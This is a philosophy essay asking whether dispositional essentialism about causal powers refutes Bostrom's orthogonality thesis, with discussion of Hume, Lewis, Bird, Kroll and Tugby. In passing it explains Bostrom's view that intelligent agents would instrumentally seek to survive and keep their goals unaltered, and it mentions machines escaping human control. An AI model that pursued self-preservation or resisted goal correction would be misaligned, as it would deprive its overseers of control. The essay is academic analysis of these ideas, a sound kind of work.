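# Dispositional essentialism and the claim that intelligence can be paired with any goal

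## The claim about goals, the claim about powers, and the argument that joins them

The orthogonality thesis, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, is roughly the claim that an agent's intelligence leaves open what the agent wants. Dispositional essentialism is the metaphysical view that some properties have their causal powers by nature, so that nothing could have such a property without its powers. The two bear on each other because both concern what is possible. If intelligence were such a property, and its nature included the pursuit of certain ends, then some agents that are possible according to the orthogonality thesis could not exist.

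### Bostrom's thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." In less formal terms, he wrote that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The thesis can be pictured as a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, where each point stands for a possible agent. An artificial intelligence that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay could be as intelligent as you like, and so could one that wants only as many paperclips as possible.

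*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defines a final goal as an end that an agent values for its own sake. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström 2021) describes an instrumental goal as "merely a stepping stone" to a final one. The thesis covers only final goals. Bostrom expects intelligent agents to have similar instrumental goals, since staying in existence and keeping their goals unaltered help with almost any project. So if every intelligent agent wanted to survive, that would not be evidence against the thesis.

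Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He chose this sense to distinguish it from "rationality", which some philosophers define more demandingly. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man might still be a superb planner and therefore intelligent in the sense that matters to the thesis. Bostrom also argues that even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, an agent might lack the faculty for grasping them and still plan perfectly well.

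Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to this use of "intelligence". They argue that the usual case for existential risk from AI switches between two senses of the word, using "general" intelligence to discuss machines escaping human control and "instrumental" intelligence to discuss which goals a machine can have. A generally intelligent agent, they say, could also reflect on whether its goals were good. Häggström replies that he can think of no cognitive skill that would not serve some goal, and that until someone names one, all intelligence may as well count as instrumental.

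That dispute creates a problem for anyone who thinks that having certain ends is part of being intelligent. She can argue that even skill at planning requires certain ends, but that looks hard to show. Or she can argue that intelligence is more than skill at planning, but then Bostrom can answer that she has changed the subject.

### Possible, which is not the same as likely

Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis implies most combinations of goal and intelligence are "logically possible", but not that anyone could easily give a superintelligent system a goal of their choosing. The thesis also implies nothing about which combinations will be common, so it could be true even if every advanced system ever built were kind.

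He also allows exceptions, which is why he writes "more or less" twice. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. An agent that urgently wants to be stupid and can rewrite itself might not stay intelligent for long.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish two versions of the thesis. On the strong version, more or less any pair of goal and intelligence level is compatible in any given environment. On the weak version, more or less any pair is compatible in some environment. Their counterexamples concern an AI among powerful rivals who can partly see its goals. Such an AI may achieve its present goals better by rewriting them, for instance so that others can trust its promises, and how it rewrites them will probably depend on how intelligent it is. Miller and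 his colleagues point out that these cases count only against the strong version. An objection from the nature of intelligence would go further, because if that nature excluded a goal, no environment could contain an intelligent agent with that goal.

The phrase "logically possible" complicates the argument, because essentialists talk about metaphysical possibility, which is narrower. Many philosophers think that water without hydrogen involves no contradiction but is still impossible, given what water is. A defender of Bostrom could therefore accept everything the essentialists say about intelligence and still say that the pairings they rule out involve no contradiction. That reply is correct, but it gives up most of what made the thesis interesting. Arguments about catastrophic risk, as Tarsney describes them, for example, use the thesis to claim that training a very capable system does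 not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. For that purpose, the thesis has to be about agents that could really exist.

### Two doctrines that carry Hume's name

Why believe that intelligence and goals pair freely? Two ideas of David Hume's lend support, and they are easy to run together.

The Humean theory of motivation is about minds. Hume thought that a belief, even one about what it would be good to do, cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom uses this against the argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to hold certain beliefs, perhaps about morality, and that those beliefs would produce certain motives. If Hume was right, the agent could acquire the beliefs without its motives changing.

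Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, splits the theory into two propositions. The first is that action requires a desire, and that the only other mental state it requires is a belief about means to ends. The second is that reasoning can end in a changed desire only if a desire was among its premises. The second helps Bostrom more, since it would mean that no argument, however good, could persuade a paperclip maximiser to stop wanting paperclips unless the reasoning drew on a desire it already had.

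Sinhababu claims this only for human beings, though, and does not think it a necessary truth. Some nonhuman agent might have moral judgments that motivate it on their own. The orthogonality thesis could still hold, because it requires only that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal be possible in some agent. It would be enough if minds that work as Sinhababu thinks ours do were possible at every level of intelligence. His evidence, which comes from how people deliberate and feel, does not show that they are. Bostrom's case for the thesis does not depend on the theory. He thinks the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate on their own, provided that an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override them, or that high intelligence need not bring those beliefs, or that someone could build a powerful optimiser with nothing much like beliefs and desires.

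Hume's dictum is that there are no necessary connections between distinct existences, and it applies to everything, including minds. The metaphysician David Lewis turned it into a rule for working out what is possible, which Wilson (2021) quotes and examines in *Plenitude and Recombination*. Under this rule, any two things can exist together, provided they occupy different positions in space and time, and either can exist without the other. For example, if there could be a dragon and there could be a unicorn, there could be a dragon beside a unicorn. If there could be a talking head on a body, there could be one without a body. Recombination is the inference from the dictum to the conclusion that distinct things and properties can occur together or apart in any arrangement.

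Applied to agents, the inference starts from the premises that a superintelligent agent is possible and that an agent whose final goal is to make paperclips, perhaps an unintelligent one, is also possible. Intelligence and goals are distinct, so a superintelligent agent with that final goal is possible too.

Lewis's rule does not establish by itself that intelligence can be paired with any goal. It rearranges what is already possible, and he admitted in his letters that it does not by itself deliver wholly new kinds of property, so a defender needs other grounds for holding that superintelligence and wanting paperclips are each possible. The rule also covers only things in separate positions, whereas an agent's intelligence and goals belong to the same agent. The inference looks safest for a machine that stores its goal in one component and plans with another, since an engineer could replace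 one and keep the other. Even then, as Bostrom notes, the goal may have to fit with the machine's decision processes before it counts as the machine's goal. For a mind with no such division, a defender has to extend the rule to the properties of a single thing, and first has to show that intelligence and goals are distinct. The opponent denies that they are distinct, and if pursuing some end is part of what intelligence is, the rule cannot be used to recombine them.

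The Humean theory of motivation and Hume's dictum, which denies necessary connections between distinct existences, are connected. Smith's *The Refined Moral Problem* repeats a formula from his 1994 book on which an agent is motivated to act if and only if she has a suitable desire and means-end belief, where belief and desire are, in Hume's phrase, "distinct existences". But one can hold either doctrine without the other. A theory of human motivation could survive the discovery that some properties elsewhere in nature have necessary connections. A dispositional essentialist rejects Hume's dictum but can still accept that no belief motivates anyone by itself. If she thinks that intelligence brings an aim with it, she can say that the aim comes with the capacity itself, without appealing to the agent's beliefs.

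### Powers

A fragile glass would break if someone knocked it onto a stone floor. It may stand in a cupboard for a century without breaking, and it is fragile the whole time. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions, it seems that nothing a thing actually does is necessary for it to have its dispositions.

Nobody seriously denies that glasses are fragile in this sense, but philosophers disagree about what explains it. *Dispositions and Powers* (Friend and Kimpton-Nye 2023) reserves "disposition" for the relatively uncontroversial property that we ascribe when we call something fragile, and "power" for a hypothetical property that metaphysicians posit to explain why the thing behaves as it does.

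A Humean doesn't need powers to explain why the glass breaks. On her account, the glass has a certain molecular structure, and the laws of nature happen to make things with that structure break when they hit stone. Under other laws, things with the same structure might have bounced. She treats the structure as a categorical property, a property whose causal role is not part of its nature. If the property behind the breaking is instead a power, then disposing the glass to break is part of what that property is, and nothing could have it and be disposed to bounce, whatever the laws were. Breaking is the power's manifestation. Metaphysicians also say that the power is directed toward breaking, meaning that it is a power for breaking even if the glass never breaks.

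Dispositional essentialists hold that some or all real properties are powers. The name comes from Brian Ellis and Caroline Lierse, whose *Dispositional Essentialism* (1994) cites Sydney Shoemaker among its predecessors. On Shoemaker's view, properties differ because they dispose their bearers to do different things. In *Powers and Dispositions* (2002), Ellis takes his Humean opponents to believe that inanimate matter is passive, that causal powers are not real properties, and that the laws of nature are contingent regularities imposed on things whose identities do not depend on them. Essentialists reject this view of laws and hold that things behave as they do because of what they are. Their main argument starts from the idea that little seems to remain of a property once one subtracts everything it does.

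### The objection

An objector can now put the two subjects together as follows.

(1) Some properties are powers: nothing can have the property without its causal profile.

(2) What a power is by nature directed toward can settle what its bearer finally aims at.

(3) Intelligence is by nature directed toward some ends and not others.

(4) Intelligence, in people and in machines, is a power in the sense of (1).

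So some final goals cannot be paired with intelligence.

A property's causal profile is the full list of what it disposes its bearers to do, and in which conditions.

No published work seems to contain this whole argument, though different people have published its parts. Premise (1) comes from Ellis and his allies. The nearest support for (2) comes from metaphysicians who want to bring purposes back into nature. In *Teleology*, Tugby grounds many cases of goal-directedness in powers, and in *Finality revived*, Oderberg (2016) argues that the directedness of physical powers and the directedness of thought are two kinds of directedness toward an end. Müller and Cannon's complaint resembles (3), but it relies on the ability to reflect on goals, not on a theory of powers. As for (4), philosophers already dispute whether "intelligent" picks out a real property with effects of its own, as they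 do for "fragile".

The conclusion depends on every premise, although (4) already entails (1), because intelligence cannot be a power if there are no powers. But (1) is the general metaphysical claim, and a follower of Lewis will reject it. She can agree that in our world intelligence always comes with certain aims, but she thinks this is contingent, and that in a world with other laws equally clever agents want something else.

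Someone who believes in powers may still reject (2). A fragile glass is directed toward breaking, but breaking is not its goal. If intelligence is directed toward true belief, for example, only in this sense, then an agent could be intelligent and care only about paperclips, using true beliefs only as tools.

Without (3), the argument does not exclude any particular goal. Bostrom's definition of intelligence suggests a capacity for finding the means to whatever end the agent has. That capacity could be real and have its nature essentially, and an agent with it could still have any goal.

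Premise (4) connects the argument to the agents Bostrom is writing about. If human intelligence is a power with ends of its own, while machines get similar results from quite different properties, then human goals have limits that machine goals lack. Bostrom could accept that, since his subject is artificial minds.

Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion follows only if they are read strictly. Premise (2) contains the word "can", so the direction of intelligence has to settle the final aims of everything that could possibly be intelligent. If it did so only in some cases, the remaining agents could want anything. An agent can also have several final goals. One whose intelligence gave it a final interest in truth might want paperclips too. The premises would then exclude an agent that wants only paperclips, and perhaps one that wants its own ignorance, but not one that wants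 both truth and paperclips.

Bostrom qualifies his thesis with "more or less" and concedes that a few pairings are impossible, so an argument that ruled out a handful of other odd ones would be compatible with it. To count against the thesis, an argument would have to rule out many pairings, or the ones that people worry about, such as a superintelligence with no final concern for human beings.

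## Which combinations essential powers rule out

Philosophers argued about premise (1) of the objection, that some properties are powers, long before anyone applied it to machines. How much it helps the objector depends on which combinations of properties it rules out.

Let P be a property, S a triggering circumstance and M a response. Of at least some properties, the essentialist claims:

□∀x(Px → D(S,M)x)

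The box means "necessarily", and D(S,M)x means that x is disposed to M when S, so the formula means that, necessarily, whatever has P is disposed to M when S. For example, *Dispositional Essentialism* treats inertial mass as the capacity of a body to resist acceleration by a given force. If that is right, no possible body has mass without being disposed to resist a push.

The formula is uncontroversial when P is fragility itself, but philosophers dispute whether it holds for the properties that explain fragility. D. M. Armstrong held that natural properties have "a nature of their own" (quoted in Chakravartty 2003, *The Dispositional Essentialist View of Properties and Laws*). On his view, the same property could have different effects in another world, two properties could have the same effects, and a property might have no effects at all. Philosophers call the nature a property has apart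 from everything it does its quiddity. Lewis believed in quiddities too. He thought laws only describe the pattern of events, while Armstrong thought they are relations between properties that produce the pattern. But both thought that a property could have had a different causal role.

### Why a property might need its role

Shoemaker's theory, as Rupert quotes it in *The Causal Theory of Properties and the Causal Theory of Reference*, holds that a property's causal features are essential to it and that "properties having the same causal features are identical". The essentiality claim implies that a property cannot change its causal role between possible worlds, and the identity claim implies that two properties cannot share a role. The double-aspect theorist whom *What a Structuralist Theory of Properties Could Not Be* criticises accepts only the essentiality claim, since she ties each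 property to its causal profile but lets several properties have the same profile. Premise (1) requires only the essentiality claim.

One argument for dispositional essentialism starts from the fact that we learn about properties through their effects on our instruments and ultimately on us. If two properties could exchange roles, a world where they had done so would look exactly like ours, and we could never tell which property was which. Lewis accepted this, remarking that nobody had ever promised him he was capable of knowing everything.

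Bird thinks the problem is worse than Lewis allowed. According to Friend and Kimpton-Nye, he points out that if quiddities exist, two or more properties might both play the role we associate with mass. We could not detect this, and so could not know whether the word "mass" picks out any one thing. This serious worry supports Shoemaker's identity claim, but the objector doesn't need that claim. The double-aspect theorist, who fixes the roles and allows duplicates, faces the same worry. The argument from exchanged roles does bear on premise (1), but it shows that Lewis's view makes quiddities unknowable, which he was willing to accept. Jonathan Schaffer thinks we can know them.

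Ellis and Lierse rely more on science. They observe that, with few exceptions, the most fundamental properties we know of are powers, capacities and propensities. An electron, for example, is whatever is disposed to interact with fields and other particles as electrons do, and physics has no further description of what underlies those dispositions. They say this argument appears decisive against the view that every disposition rests on categorical properties.

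The argument seems weaker than that. If Lewis were right that we have access only to what properties do, physics would describe them in just this way whether or not they had quiddities. The argument does show that physicists have no use for quiddities, which gives a philosopher who wants to posit no more than science requires some reason to drop them.

Ellis and Lierse do better against the categoricalists' arguments. Categoricalists say that a disposition must rest on something else, since it can persist for years without showing itself. But it could rest on another disposition, unless one assumes that only categorical properties can last unsupported, which is the claim in dispute. Categoricalists also say that two things can't differ only in their dispositions. Ellis and Lierse agree that they can't differ in just one, but reply that a second disposition may explain the difference. For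 example, two people who differ in mathematical ability must differ in some other way too, but that may be in their capacity to recognise patterns.

### Laws that could not have been otherwise

Many essentialists care most about what powers do for laws of nature. Bird's derivation of a law takes a few steps. Suppose P is a power, so that the formula above is true of it. Bird adds that, necessarily, a thing is disposed to M when S if and only if it would M if S occurred. It follows that, necessarily, whatever has P would M if S occurred. Now take anything that has P, in a situation where S does occur. It will M. Since this could be any object in any world, the result is:

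□∀x((Px ∧ Sx) → Mx)

Bird has derived this law from the nature of a property. Ellis and Lierse give the example of an electric field. A field with a certain strength at a point exerts a certain force on a unit positive charge placed there, because exerting that force on such a charge is what it is for the field to have that strength. They modify the account for processes that involve chance. A radium atom has a propensity to decay, and the resulting law gives its probability of decaying within a given time.

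On this account, we can use laws to work out what would have happened in situations that never arose, because a property keeps its dispositions in those situations. In *The Nature of Natural Laws* (1982), Chris Swoyer defends the same view, that laws are metaphysically necessary relations between properties. He argues for it first from the features of laws and then from the nature of properties.

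Someone may reject Lewis's picture of laws without accepting essential powers. Hildebrand (2020), in *Non-Humean theories of natural necessity*, sorts the alternatives by the basic ingredient each one posits, and essential powers are only one option. On Armstrong's view, laws govern events but could have been different. Lange (2004), in *A Note on Scientific Essentialism, Laws of Nature, and Counterfactual Conditionals*, argues that essentialists can explain why laws support claims about what would have happened only by using devices as ad hoc as those they criticize in regularity theories. He prefers an account on which laws are contingent but have their own kind of necessity.

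The obvious objection to Bird's result is that laws do not seem necessary in the strongest sense. Kistler, who defends the necessity of at least some laws in *Necessary Laws*, illustrates the usual opinion with the claim that metals could have contracted when heated. Essentialists typically reply that we have misdescribed what we imagine. There may be a world where something very like metal contracts when heated, but that stuff has a different property from the one that makes our metals expand.

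That reply creates a difficulty for the objector. Even if intelligence does bring certain aims with it, there may be a world containing a different property whose bearers plan just as well and want only paperclips. The objector can decline to call that property intelligence, but its bearers are still intelligent in Bostrom's sense. So if the objector uses this reply to defend essential laws against the metals example, those laws no longer seem to count against the orthogonality thesis.

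An objector could avoid this by denying that any possible world has properties other than ours. In *Schaffer on Laws of Nature*, Alastair Wilson defends a view this strong, modal necessitarianism, on which the actual laws are the laws of every possible world. *Laws of Nature* makes clear that a modal necessitarian can't use the reply about metals, because she does not believe in the world that the reply redescribes. She has to explain the appearance of contingency in some other way. Her view also doesn't establish the objection's conclusion by itself. It implies that the possible agents are those that can exist under our laws, but she still has to find out whether these include a superintelligence that wants only paperclips.

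### Identities that depend on each other

The other main complaint is that a theory like Shoemaker's never explains what any property is. Richard Swinburne put it as a problem about knowledge in *Properties, causation, and projectibility* (1980). We have grounds for attributing a power only if we know its effects, and every effect is the having of some property. If those properties are also nothing but powers, we must know their effects first, and so on, so nobody could justifiably attribute any power to anything.

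Chakravartty replies that the series ends with an effect we perceive. We attribute a temperature to the room by looking at a thermometer, and because we see the thermometer's state, we do not need to know its further effects. Those effects may even determine which property the state is, but we can recognise the property without tracing them.

The objection also has a metaphysical version. If a power is only a power to bring about another power, which is only a power to bring about a third, it can seem that nothing ever actually has a character. Chakravartty answers that a disposition is already present in its bearer, whatever happens next, and is not made up of the things it would lead to.

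Friend and Kimpton-Nye find a related but harder problem. On the version of essentialism they attribute to Bird and Chakravartty, properties are like points in a diagram, dispositional relations are the lines between them, and each property's identity depends on its place in the diagram. But the diagram consists of those points and lines, so the properties explain the structure and the structure explains the properties. This is circular if explanation can run only one way. Some philosophers reply that explanation of this kind can run both ways. Others deny that a power's nature consists wholly of dispositions. They think a power has a character of its own, which can be described without mentioning dispositions and which guarantees that the power has them.

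The objector doesn't need to settle that argument, because the formula requires a necessary connection between a property and a disposition, and both accounts provide one. The circularity is a problem only for someone who thinks that every property, or every fundamental one, gets its identity from such relations. Premise (1) concerns only some properties, and Ellis and Lierse themselves count spatial and temporal relations as categorical.

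On balance, the premise is respectable but unproven. The best argument for it is probably the argument from laws, which Lange criticizes. Friend and Kimpton-Nye report that even philosophers who believe in powers disagree about how compelling the arguments from knowledge and from science are.

### Having a power and not showing it

Bird's law is stronger than the formula he started from because he added the claim that a thing is disposed to M when S if and only if it would M if S occurred. Without that claim, even if the premise is true, one can't conclude that whatever has P will M when S.

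A mask is something that stops a power from manifesting without removing it. A fragile vase in bubble wrap survives a knock, and a poison does no harm to someone who has also taken the antidote. Friend and Kimpton-Nye write the poison case as an equation. Let each letter be 1 if the thing it stands for is so and 0 if it is not: the substance is poisonous (P), someone swallows it (I), the antidote goes with it (A), and harm follows (H). Then

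H = P × I × (1 − A).

With the antidote, A is 1 and H is 0, although P and I are still 1 and the substance is just as poisonous.

A fink interferes in a different way, by changing the power itself at the moment of testing. The philosopher C. B. Martin described electrical cases, such as a wire that is live until a conductor touches it and then goes dead because of a fuse. So current would not flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the wire is live while nothing touches it.

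Sungho Choi denies that masks raise any problem for dispositions like the disposition to break when struck. He says that a vase in bubble wrap lacks that disposition but has the disposition to break when struck without the wrap. Friend and Kimpton-Nye object that a vase would then gain and lose dispositions whenever someone packed or unpacked it. An essentialist has another reason to disagree with Choi. Packing the vase doesn't change its own structure, so if packing removed the disposition, the structure would not necessitate it, and the formula would be false of that structure. The essentialist therefore has to say that the packed vase is still disposed to break when struck, even though it would not break if struck.

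One can try to close the gap by saying that whatever has P will M when S, provided that nothing interferes. But it is hard to specify "nothing interferes" without either listing endless possibilities or meaning only "provided that it does M". Bird argues that his added claim holds for fundamental dispositions, and this is at least plausible for finks, since an electron has no inner parts that could act as a fuse. But intelligence, if it is a power at all, is not a fundamental one, and people and machines have many parts.

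Even if intelligence disposes any agent that comes to understand human beings to care about their welfare, an engineer could give a paperclip-making agent a component that restores its original goals whenever they begin to shift. The agent would keep its intelligence, and with it the disposition to care, but would go on making paperclips. The formula allows for this agent, just as it allows for the packed vase.

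### Powers that only tend

Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum go further, holding that powers tend toward their manifestations and never necessitate them. Friend and Kimpton-Nye count them among the philosophers who refuse to explain this link in terms of any other kind of possibility or necessity. A tendency is supposed to be more than a bare possibility, since a struck match could in principle do many things but tends to light. The argument that it is less than a necessity starts from interference. If striking a match necessitated a flame, striking it would still necessitate one whatever else were added, because extra facts cannot undo a necessity. But striking it in a gust of wind does not necessitate a flame, so striking it does not necessitate one even when the air is still and the match lights.

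A critic will say that the complete set of conditions, including still air, does necessitate the flame. But the set is complete only if it excludes every possible interference, so the problem with "nothing interferes" returns.

If Mumford and Anjum are right, the strength of the objection depends on how the objector thinks intelligence brings a goal with it. If the goal is a manifestation, something that intelligence produces when an agent exercises it, the objector can conclude at most that intelligent agents tend to acquire certain goals and lose others. Bostrom can accept that conclusion, because it doesn't make any combination of intelligence and goal impossible.

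The objector could say instead that the goal belongs to the power itself, so that an agent has the goal by being intelligent, even before exercising the power. Masks and tendencies would then be irrelevant, since nothing could interfere between having the power and having the goal. In that case she needs to show that to have a power that is for something is to have that thing as a goal, which is what premise (2) is about.

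### Mass and charge

The objection may still seem to rule out some pairings, because essentialists accept fewer possibilities than Humeans do. An example from physics shows which possibilities they reject.

Mass and electric charge have different causal roles. Mass makes a thing resist acceleration, and charge makes it attract or repel other charged things. For simplicity, suppose that each property has one of these two roles and that they can't share a role. The Humean then counts two possible arrangements, the actual one and one in which mass and charge swap roles. The essentialist counts only one, because she holds that whatever property has the charge role is charge. On her view, the supposed second arrangement is the actual one with the names exchanged.

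A given object may have both mass and charge, mass alone, charge alone, or neither. The Humean allows all four cases under each of her two arrangements, which makes eight. The essentialist allows all four under her single arrangement. She rules out the four cases in which the properties swap roles, but she still allows an object to have either property with or without the other.

Actual particles have three of the four combinations of mass and charge. An electron has both properties, a neutron has mass and no net charge, and a photon has neither. No known particle has charge without mass. There may be a deep reason for that, but the claim that mass and charge each have their roles essentially does not explain it.

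Ellis and Lierse think that fundamental kinds, as well as properties, have dispositional essences, so an electron couldn't lack its charge. Every electron must have both its mass and its negative charge, but a positron has the same mass and a positive charge. A kind's essence requires its members to have certain properties together, but it doesn't prevent other things from having one without the other. So even if "intelligent being" named a natural kind whose members all care about truth, a planner that didn't care about truth would fall outside the kind and might plan just as well.

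### Nine agents

The same counting works for intelligence and goals. Three levels of intelligence and three final goals make a grid of nine cells, each with an agent that might occupy it.

| | Paperclips | Human welfare | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below human | a simple robot that bends wire | a devoted dog | an inquisitive crow |
| Human | a man obsessed with paperclips | a nurse | a scholar |
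| Far above human | Bostrom's paperclip maximiser | a benevolent superintelligence | a superintelligent inquirer |

Some of these are arguable. Perhaps a dog has no conception of anyone's welfare, and so would fall under Bostrom's exception for systems too simple to hold a complicated goal. But essentialism about powers would not be the reason for ruling out that case.

Premise (1) alone rules out no combination in the grid, even if it is true of every property there. Each level of intelligence is then a power whose profile is to find means, at that level of skill, to whatever ends the agent has. Each goal is a power whose profile is to move the agent to take whatever it believes to be the means to that goal, whether paperclips, human welfare or truth. All six properties have these profiles in every possible world, but no intelligence profile conflicts with any goal profile. The objector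 will say that this is the wrong profile for intelligence, and she may be right, but then the profile she proposes would exclude combinations, not premise (1) alone.

As with mass and charge, essentialism rules out some ways of matching roles to properties. A strict Humean about these properties could count six ways of giving the three goal roles to the three goals, including one on which wanting paperclips makes an agent look after people, while the essentialist counts only one. Few Humeans would probably insist on the other five, since most people would say that a desire that makes you look after people isn't a desire for paperclips. So the two sides may not disagree here.

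Premise (1) blocks the argument from recombination. An essentialist rejects Hume's dictum, so she need not accept that a cell is possible just because its row and column are each possible. This does not by itself show that any cell is empty.

The metaphysician Jessica Wilson questions whether we have good reason to believe the dictum. She thinks the initially plausible cases for its being true by virtue of what its words mean, or knowable by intuition, both fail, though she leaves room for indirect arguments in its favour. She also argues that Humeans already accept necessary connections between things that are only partly distinct, such as a set and its members, and that anyone who accepts certain connections of this kind should accept certain causal ones.

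Even if she is right on every count, denying the dictum only means accepting that some distinct things are necessarily connected. It doesn't follow that intelligence is necessarily connected to any particular goal. The causal connections that she thinks Humeans should accept don't establish this either, since they would be particular connections, each with its own support.

Humeans who lose confidence in the dictum can retreat to a weaker rule, which Guigon states in *Structural Parsimony* as "do not necessarily connect distinct entities beyond necessity". Under this rule, anyone who posits a necessary connection has to show that we can't do without it. For mass, Ellis and Lierse can point to how physicists identify it and to the laws that its nature would explain. An objector who wants to rule out a highly intelligent agent that cares only about paperclips would need a comparable case that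 great intelligence is necessarily connected to some aim that excludes this.

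## Whether a power's directedness is a goal

A power is directed toward its manifestation even when nothing triggers it. So if being directed toward something were the same as having it as a goal, an agent could have a goal just by being intelligent, and no mask could prevent the agent from having it. This is the reasoning behind premise (2), that what a power is directed toward by nature can determine its bearer's final goals. How plausible the premise is depends on what directedness is, and philosophers who believe in powers disagree about that.

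### What directedness might be

Kroll (2017), in *Teleological Dispositions*, describes a vase that melts in a furnace before anyone strikes it. The vase never breaks, but because it was disposed to break when struck, it seems to have been in a state that was in some sense directed at breaking, though it is difficult to say in what sense.

One proposal compares powers with thoughts. A thought is about something, which need not exist, as with a belief about unicorns. Philosophers call this intentionality, and Franz Brentano held in 1874 that only minds have it. Place (1996), in *Intentionality as the Mark of the Dispositional*, argued that all but one of the usual signs of intentionality are also signs of dispositions. George Molnar went further in 2003 and held that powers literally are states of physical intentionality, so an electron has such states because of its charge. He did not think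 electrons have minds, because he took minds to need consciousness and representation as well. William Bauer has since developed the approach.

In a reply that Tugby reports, Bird grants that powers are directed toward something that may never exist, but he denies that they have the other signs. Someone can believe that George Orwell wrote *1984* without believing that Eric Blair did, although Orwell was Blair, and Bird finds nothing like this in powers. Thoughts can also leave out details, as when you think of a glass as standing somewhere on the bar without thinking of any particular spot. Molnar saw a parallel in an electron whose power of motion leaves open where it will land. Bird replies that Molnar confuses indeterminacy with indeterminism, because the electron will land in a definite place that isn't settled beforehand, whereas the thinker has ignored the detail.

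The objector would gain little even if Molnar were right. A belief about paperclips is directed toward paperclips in Brentano's sense, but an agent can have that belief without wanting any paperclips. Wanting is a particular attitude toward the thing one is thinking about, so showing that intelligence is directed toward truth would not show that intelligent agents want truth.

Bird and Tugby treat directedness as a relation, which raises the problem of what it relates. A cube of salt that stays dry forever is soluble, so its solubility is directed toward dissolving, but it never dissolves. Armstrong objected that such an object would have to point to a thing that does not exist. Tugby replies that the relation holds between the types solubility and dissolving, so the cube can be soluble without ever dissolving. He adds that types exist whether or not anything ever has them, which is a form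 of Platonism. Aristotelians think that a type needs at least one instance, so if nothing anywhere ever dissolved, they would have to say that nothing was soluble.

On this account, directedness is a relation between properties, and the cube of salt is not one of the things related. Red is closer to orange than to blue, but this relation between colours doesn't make a red object want anything. If intelligence is related in some way to truth, an objector still has to explain how an intelligent agent comes to want truth.

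### Ends without goals

Kroll's own account looks more promising for the objector, because he takes dispositions to be directed at ends and does not explain this directedness in terms of anything else. His argument starts from the failure of attempts to define dispositions by what would happen in given circumstances. Many of the counterexamples involve finks and masks, but he also describes a concrete block that survives any blow from a sledgehammer unless the blow lands on exactly the right spot with exactly the right force. By chance, for two seconds, any blow would land in just that way, though nobody is around to strike the block. During those two seconds the block would shatter if struck, but it is surely not disposed to shatter when struck.

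His analysis runs as follows. Write E(C,M) for the property that a thing has when it is in a state directed at this end: that it Ms when C. Then

Necessarily, a property P is a disposition if and only if there are a condition C and a type of event M such that, necessarily, P is E(C,M).

(b) Necessarily, being disposed to M when C is the same property as E(C,M).

(c) If something activates x's disposition to M when C, then, because x is in that state, either x Ms immediately or there is a process directed at the end that x Ms.

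(d) If a process is directed at an end, then, because it is, the end would come about if the process continued without interruption.

Together, Kroll's (c) and (d) imply that if something activates the disposition and x does not M at once, there is a process that would lead to x's M-ing if nothing interrupted it. When someone swallows poison, the process is the organ damage, which would end in death if no antidote interrupted it.

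In *Indirect Directness*, a short reply to Kroll, McKitrick thinks that Kroll's account leaves too much unclear to explain directedness. Tugby reports Manley and Wasserman's complaint that we understand Kroll's primitive directedness no better than we understand dispositions. The complaint seems fair if the analysis is meant as an explanation, though (c) and (d) do at least specify the role of primitive directedness.

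Premise (2) faces a different problem. Kroll's analysis covers every disposition, so if having an end in his sense were having a goal, the vase would have one. He does not describe these ends as goals. The end in E(C,M) is also conditional. The vase is directed at breaking when struck, not at getting struck and breaking. Suppose that intelligence is a disposition to reach the truth when one inquires. Then an intelligent agent is in a state directed at the end that it reaches the truth when it inquires, and an agent that never inquires can be in that state too. Once an agent starts inquiring, there may be a process directed unconditionally at the truth, but the analysis doesn't imply that the agent will start or care how the process turns out.

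Oderberg comes closest to supporting the objector here, since he sets out to revive the final causes of Aristotle and the medieval scholastics, who held that everything that acts does so for an end. He explains this finality by what he calls specific indifference. A power is specific because it has a limited range of manifestations, and indifferent to the circumstances in which they occur. Salt dissolves in certain liquids but doesn't grow leaves or turn into gold in them. It dissolves whether the water is in a glass or a bucket, and whether it is added today or tomorrow. Circumstances are whatever is inessential to the manifestation, and identifying them takes empirical work, since temperature may matter to one substance and not to another.

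This gives "end" a fairly clear and modest meaning. Oderberg ridicules the idea that a final cause is a little agent inside a thing that makes it act, and he does not think that salt has a reason to dissolve as a diner has a reason to season a salad. A rational agent acts for ends using concepts, and salt has none. So he takes acting for an end to be a genus, with the behaviour of salt in one species and human action in another. Belonging to the genus does not imply belonging to the second species. If intelligence is a power, it has an end in the generic sense, as every power does, but we cannot yet infer anything from this about what intelligent agents want.

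### Plastic and persistent powers

These accounts don't give a way to tell when an end is also a goal, but Tugby (2024) offers one in *The property of goal-directedness*. He thinks all powers are directed toward ends, but only some powers of complex systems are directed toward goals.

He takes the distinguishing features from a theory that Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener, Ernest Nagel and others developed from the 1940s onward, partly to describe what homing missiles and thermostats have in common with animals. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, that would otherwise stop it from reaching the outcome. A falcon released anywhere in a grassy field will make its way to its prey, and it will change direction if the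 prey runs. A rolling marble does not correct its course when someone pushes it aside.

Plasticity and persistence come in degrees, so the line between systems that are goal-directed and those that aren't is blurred. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom whichever way you nudge it. Nagel excluded such cases by requiring that the relevant parts of the system be able to vary independently. A steam engine's governor meets this requirement because, if you disconnected it, its arms could spin at any speed whatever the engine was doing. The forces on the ball don't meet it, because the laws of motion fix them together. Tugby is inclined to count systems with fairly little plasticity and persistence as goal-directed. That may be how biologists and engineers talk, but the lower the standard, the less a "goal" of this kind has to do with what Bostrom means by a final goal.

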